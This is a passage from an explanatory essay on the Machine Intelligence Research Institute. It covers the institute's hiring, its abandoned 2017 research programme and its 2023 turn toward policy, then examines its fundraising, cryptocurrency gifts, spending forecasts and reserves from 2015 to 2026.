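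Others were more favourable. Ben Pace thought the policy very bad for building up a field but sensible for an organisation that wanted only to make research progress. Davidmanheim knew the mental strain Soares had described because it also arises in biosecurity, where discussing a defence in public can give an attacker ideas. These replies support Soares's claim that working in public has a cost, but they don't resolve the donors' problem.

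### The larger team and the research it was for

In December 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. It had previously planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and then stop. It now expected to exceed that size because its new research needed engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician it had looked for before.

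Hiring was slow at first, and by late 2018 MIRI had grown by two people. In MIRI's review of 2018, published the following May, Bourgon reported a gain of three and thought a gain of six to eight most likely by the end of 2019. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported a gain of eight, with a ninth due in February, for a total of 20. Workshops had become its main way of finding recruits. In 2018 it ran eight for programmers and computer scientists new to the subject, which led to one full-time hire, four interns and about ten people with good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI had fallen slightly short of its target, and it planned to hire about ten more people by the end of 2021.

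MIRI hired the new staff mostly for the research it began in 2017, which Soares described only in outline. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a very large number of internal values little by little until the system performs well, but leaves its makers with little idea of how the system works. MIRI wanted a different foundation that was as broadly useful but transparent from the start. It was also looking for parts of thinking that could be made easy to inspect, and testing some alignment problems in software. The work grew out of separate ideas by Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of it around 2015.

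This was very different from AAMLS. Soares thought that an AGI built on the principles of the day would be too opaque to align, even after great progress in making such systems more robust. So although MIRI now thought it more likely that AGI would resemble existing systems, it put its main effort into an alternative to them. That was consistent if the existing approach was hopeless, but MIRI then had to invent a replacement and get developers to adopt it in time.

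MIRI sounded steadily less confident in its public reports. In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In May 2019 Bourgon called progress in 2018 "steady and significant" but much slower than MIRI would have liked. In December 2019 Soares said that he felt less confused every week but was disappointed to have spent so long reducing his confusion instead of getting exciting results, which he still expected "before too long".

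A year later he gave up on the project. In the update that MIRI (2020) published that December, he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He stopped partly because he thought AGI might arrive before work at this pace could matter.

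If MIRI had only carried the idea out badly, another group might succeed, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat the attempt. MIRI gave no technical details in the post, so outsiders could not tell which of the three explanations was right. In 2018 Soares had listed the loss of outside criticism among the drawbacks of secrecy, and here secrecy also limited what others could learn from the failure.

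Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to new experiments. Some readers thought MIRI was also giving up agent foundations, although its theorists had published new work that year, including a framework by Garrabrant for describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. An employee corrected these readers in an online discussion, explaining that MIRI was scaling back only the directions it had begun in 2017.

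### From research to policy

MIRI did not find a replacement for the failed project. Over the next two years, it looked for better plans and supported both older lines of research on a smaller scale. It kept the agent foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it.

In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make progress on the core problems of alignment and had no plans to influence the field. MIRI changed course in 2023, as Bourgon explained in its strategy post of January 2024. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. Its first aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, its second was to explain the danger to a wide audience in support of that agreement, and its third was research.

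Two developments in 2023 prompted the change. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and the public and politicians took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or about 2032. Bourgon admitted that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to work, but said that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed, arguing in a footnote that research remained MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term and that MIRI should do more technical work to help regulators set safety standards.

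MIRI has kept to its new direction. In a job advertisement from December 2025, it described its work as largely split between communications and technical governance research, which concerns how governments could monitor and restrict AI development. It wanted to build on the success of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a year of "ambitious experimentation" in reaching new audiences. The same month, yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, invited applications for an eight-week governance fellowship in 2026, partly as a way to find permanent staff. In spring 2026 MIRI still had a few people in research posts, including Sam Eisenstat, whose hiring it had announced three days after the 2016 review.

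## Money: what was raised, what was spent and how well it was forecast

In January 2016, MIRI's main financial goal was to close the gap between its growing budget and its income. To support about ten full-time researchers, it needed to take in "close to $2M per year" by mid-2017 and keep doing so. Bourgon reported in MIRI's review of 2016 that the year's donations had passed that figure. He called this a "preliminary fulfillment" of the goal, assuming MIRI could sustain it.

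MIRI estimated its 2017 costs well. It spent about $2.1 million and ended the year with about eleven research staff. It raised far more than it spent.

| Year | Raised, by MIRI's annual review | Contributions on the tax return | Spending on the tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 |
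| 2018 | Just over $5.1 million | $5,518,515 | $3,660,550 |

The tax figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, part of the news organisation's database of nonprofits' tax returns. They agree with Bourgon's totals to within half a percent for the first three years, but the 2018 return shows about $400,000 more than he reported, a difference of about 8%. He had warned of small differences from the audited accounts. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a more detailed breakdown of the 2018 return, shows that money owed to MIRI rose by about $680,000 that year, so Bourgon may have left out gifts that donors promised in 2018 and paid later.

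Because MIRI passed $2 million in 2016, California law also required it to have its accounts audited. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an auditor's report for every year from 2016 to 2025. For 2018, the spending on the tax return matches the audited figure to the dollar.

### 2016: two large gifts and a late rush

MIRI raised about $700,000 (44%) more in 2016 than in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000, and Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist who later joined MIRI's board, gave $300,000. Without these two gifts, the total would have been slightly lower than in 2015.

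Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. It decided against this because of doubts about the research. It gave the smaller sum partly to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on its review.

In 2016, MIRI also tried holding one fundraiser instead of two. Its summer and winter campaigns of 2015 had together raised $960,159. The 2016 campaign ran from mid-September to the end of October, with a basic target of $750,000 and higher targets of $1 million and $1.25 million (MIRI, 2016). It raised $595,947, about a fifth less than the basic target.

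MIRI then received about $430,000 in December, more than in December 2014 or 2015, when it ran winter campaigns. Bourgon thought this came mostly from existing supporters who had waited until the end of the year. He also thought some of them might have been encouraged by public recommendations, including those from Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had done much of Open Philanthropy's sceptical review and still thought MIRI a good choice for individual donors.

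### How loyal the donors were

Bourgon wrote that MIRI had retained 89% of its 2015 donors' money in 2016, compared with a US average of 46%. He added in a footnote that it had retained 45% of the donors themselves, which was about average.

The donor figure is a like-for-like comparison. The *2017 Fundraising Effectiveness Survey Report* (Levis, Miller and Williams, 2017) found that 45% of donors to 10,829 US nonprofits gave to the same organisation again in 2016.

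The dollar comparison is doubtful. When a donor gives $100 one year and $300 the next, Levis and colleagues count $100 as retained and the other $200 as a gain. By this method, a larger gift from one donor can't make up for the loss of another. Bourgon did not explain his method, but he seems to have counted the increases. In his review of 2015, he reported a one-time gift of $219,000 from an anonymous donor and $166,943 in grants from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's grants fell to $83,309 in 2016. If the anonymous donor did not give again, these two losses come to 19% of what MIRI raised in 2015. By the survey's method, MIRI could then have retained at most 81%, and the true figure would be lower because many smaller donors also left.

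Bourgon also did not name a source for his benchmark, which he described as a five-year average for a representative segment of US philanthropy. The Fundraising Effectiveness Project's *2016 Fundraising Effectiveness Survey Report* (2016) puts retention in 2015 at 46% of donors and 48% of dollars. Levis and colleagues also found 48% for dollars in 2016, but warned that their sample did not represent the whole sector. MIRI may well have beaten the average, but probably by less than Bourgon's numbers suggest.

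### The cryptocurrency boom

In 2017 MIRI raised more than two and a half times as much as in 2016. About 42% of this, or nearly $2.5 million, was in cryptocurrency. According to MIRI's review of the year, the largest of these gifts were:

- $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from an anonymous donor
- $764,970 in ether from Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum
- $367,575 in bitcoin from Christian Calderon
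- $295,899 in bitcoin from the poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, as part of a matching challenge

Together they come to about $2.44 million, so nearly all of the cryptocurrency came from four sources.

Open Philanthropy also paid MIRI $1.25 million, the first of three yearly instalments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives the full amount as $3.75 million. A year before making this commitment, Open Philanthropy had declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years.

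MIRI had a goal of raising $3 million in 2017, and its December fundraiser took it far beyond that. The highest of the fundraiser's three targets was $1.25 million, and it raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors (MIRI, 2017). MIRI's annual number of donors rose from 571 to 745. Bourgon called this a 38% increase, but it was 30% by his published numbers.

MIRI would have raised about $3.4 million in 2017 without the cryptocurrency, and about $2.1 million without both the cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy's money. Even the lower amount would have met the January 2016 goal.

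Bourgon wrote that 2017 looked "very much like an outlier year", and in MIRI's review of 2018 he said that year's figures supported this. Total donations fell by 12%, and those in cryptocurrency fell by $1.2 million, to 23% of the total. But MIRI still raised more than twice as much as in 2016, and its income from other sources grew to about $3.9 million. Its largest gift from an individual in 2018, $1.02 million, again came from an anonymous Ethereum investor. Later tax returns show contributions of $4.5 million in 2019, $7.6 million in 2020 and $25.8 million in 2021, so 2017 was exceptional only compared with earlier years.

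### Forecasts and actual spending

The table compares MIRI's forecasts with what it spent. The final figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Bourgon, and those for 2019 and 2020 come from the tax returns.

| Year | Forecasts, with the date of each | Final spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2–2.2 million (autumn 2016); $2.1–2.5 million (April 2017); about $1.9 million (December 2017) | Just under $2.1 million |
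| 2018 | $2.8 million (December 2017); about $3.5 million (late 2018) | Just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million (December 2017) | $6.05 million |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million (December 2019); slightly above $7.4 million (December 2020) | $7.72 million |

Bourgon called the projections for 2017 "fairly accurate", which is a fair description of the first two. In April 2017, MIRI's single best guess was $2.25 million, about 7% too high. Bourgon attributed the largest deviation to the departure of the researchers on the AAMLS agenda. He did not mention MIRI's December estimate of $1.9 million, which was nearly $200,000 too low with a month of the year left.

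MIRI spent about a third more in 2018 than Bourgon had forecast. He explained that it had received more money than expected and found more ways to use it. It spent about $300,000 on securing, renovating and fitting out a new office, and about $170,000 on nine research interns. It gave $54,000 to two people retraining for alignment work, and spent most of the rest of the extra programme money on workshops for computer scientists. It also raised the salaries of some staff who had earned well below market rates. Because MIRI chose to spend more, the difference is weak evidence of how well it could predict the cost of a fixed plan.

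The forecast for 2019 was much less accurate. In December 2017, MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019 if it managed to hire about ten people in two years. It nearly reached that hiring target, but spent 73% more than forecast. Higher pay was probably one reason. The tax returns show that total wages for everyone except executives more than tripled between 2017 and 2019, while the number of research staff less than doubled. MIRI overspent again in 2020, and attributed this largely to the costs of moving staff and taking precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody could reasonably have budgeted for in December 2019.

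MIRI underestimated its spending even near the end of a year. In late 2018 Bourgon expected MIRI to spend about $250,000 less than it did, and in December 2020 he expected a lower figure than the tax return shows. In late 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million that year, but the return shows $6.5 million. Different accounting rules may explain part of these gaps. In the 2018 accounts, for example, MIRI spread the cost of its renovations over several years, which is why the tax return shows less spending than Bourgon's review. But Bourgon's own final figures for 2017 and 2018 were also higher than his late estimates.

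### What the surplus paid for

In 2017, MIRI raised about $3.75 million more than it spent. Bourgon said the extra spending in 2018 used this "bonus" support, although MIRI's 2018 donations were enough to cover that year's spending. In effect, MIRI saved the surplus, and the larger reserves made it more willing to spend new donations. Its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) rose from $3.1 million at the end of 2016 to $7.6 million a year later and $8.9 million at the end of 2018. It first needed its reserves in 2019, when its spending exceeded its income by $1.3 million.

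In 2016 Soares had a different plan for this much money. He told Open Philanthropy that once MIRI had a yearly budget of $3–4 million and two years of reserves, he would stop spending time on fundraising. MIRI would put any further money into prizes for solving open technical problems in AI safety, for which it wanted $5 million. By the end of 2018, MIRI had reached both the budget and the reserves, but it had decided to build a larger team, and Bourgon reported no such prizes.

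### From reserves to a new appeal

MIRI received $25.8 million in 2021, nearly four times what it spent that year. This probably included a lot of cryptocurrency, because the first donor on MIRI's list of its largest donors is an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021.

MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. The contributions it received dropped below the old goal of $2 million, to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. It spent between $5.3 million and $6.9 million in each of those years, so its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024. It had intended to hold a fundraiser in 2024, but postponed it because it still had just over two years of reserves, partly because of a good year on the stock market. It did not know whether donors who had funded alignment research would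 also fund the policy and communications work it had taken up in 2023.

In December 2025, MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left (MIRI, 2025). It wanted two years of reserves at its projected 2026 budget of $8 million, so it asked donors for the remaining $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, agreed to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a total of $3.4 million, with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and the full $1.6 million match. Previous donors gave 62% of the $1.8 million, so some of MIRI's old supporters had accepted its new direction. The other 195 donors were new.

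MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if the match is included. The 2017 campaign raised $2.5 million, of which at most $300,000 came from that year's matching challenge, so direct donations were higher in 2017.

Two gifts in early 2026 were worth nearly four times as much as the whole campaign. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. This donor is probably the new anonymous Ethereum investor on MIRI's list of large donors for 2026. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was for years the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). MIRI said the new donations had roughly tripled its reserves and would let it hire with much more confidence.
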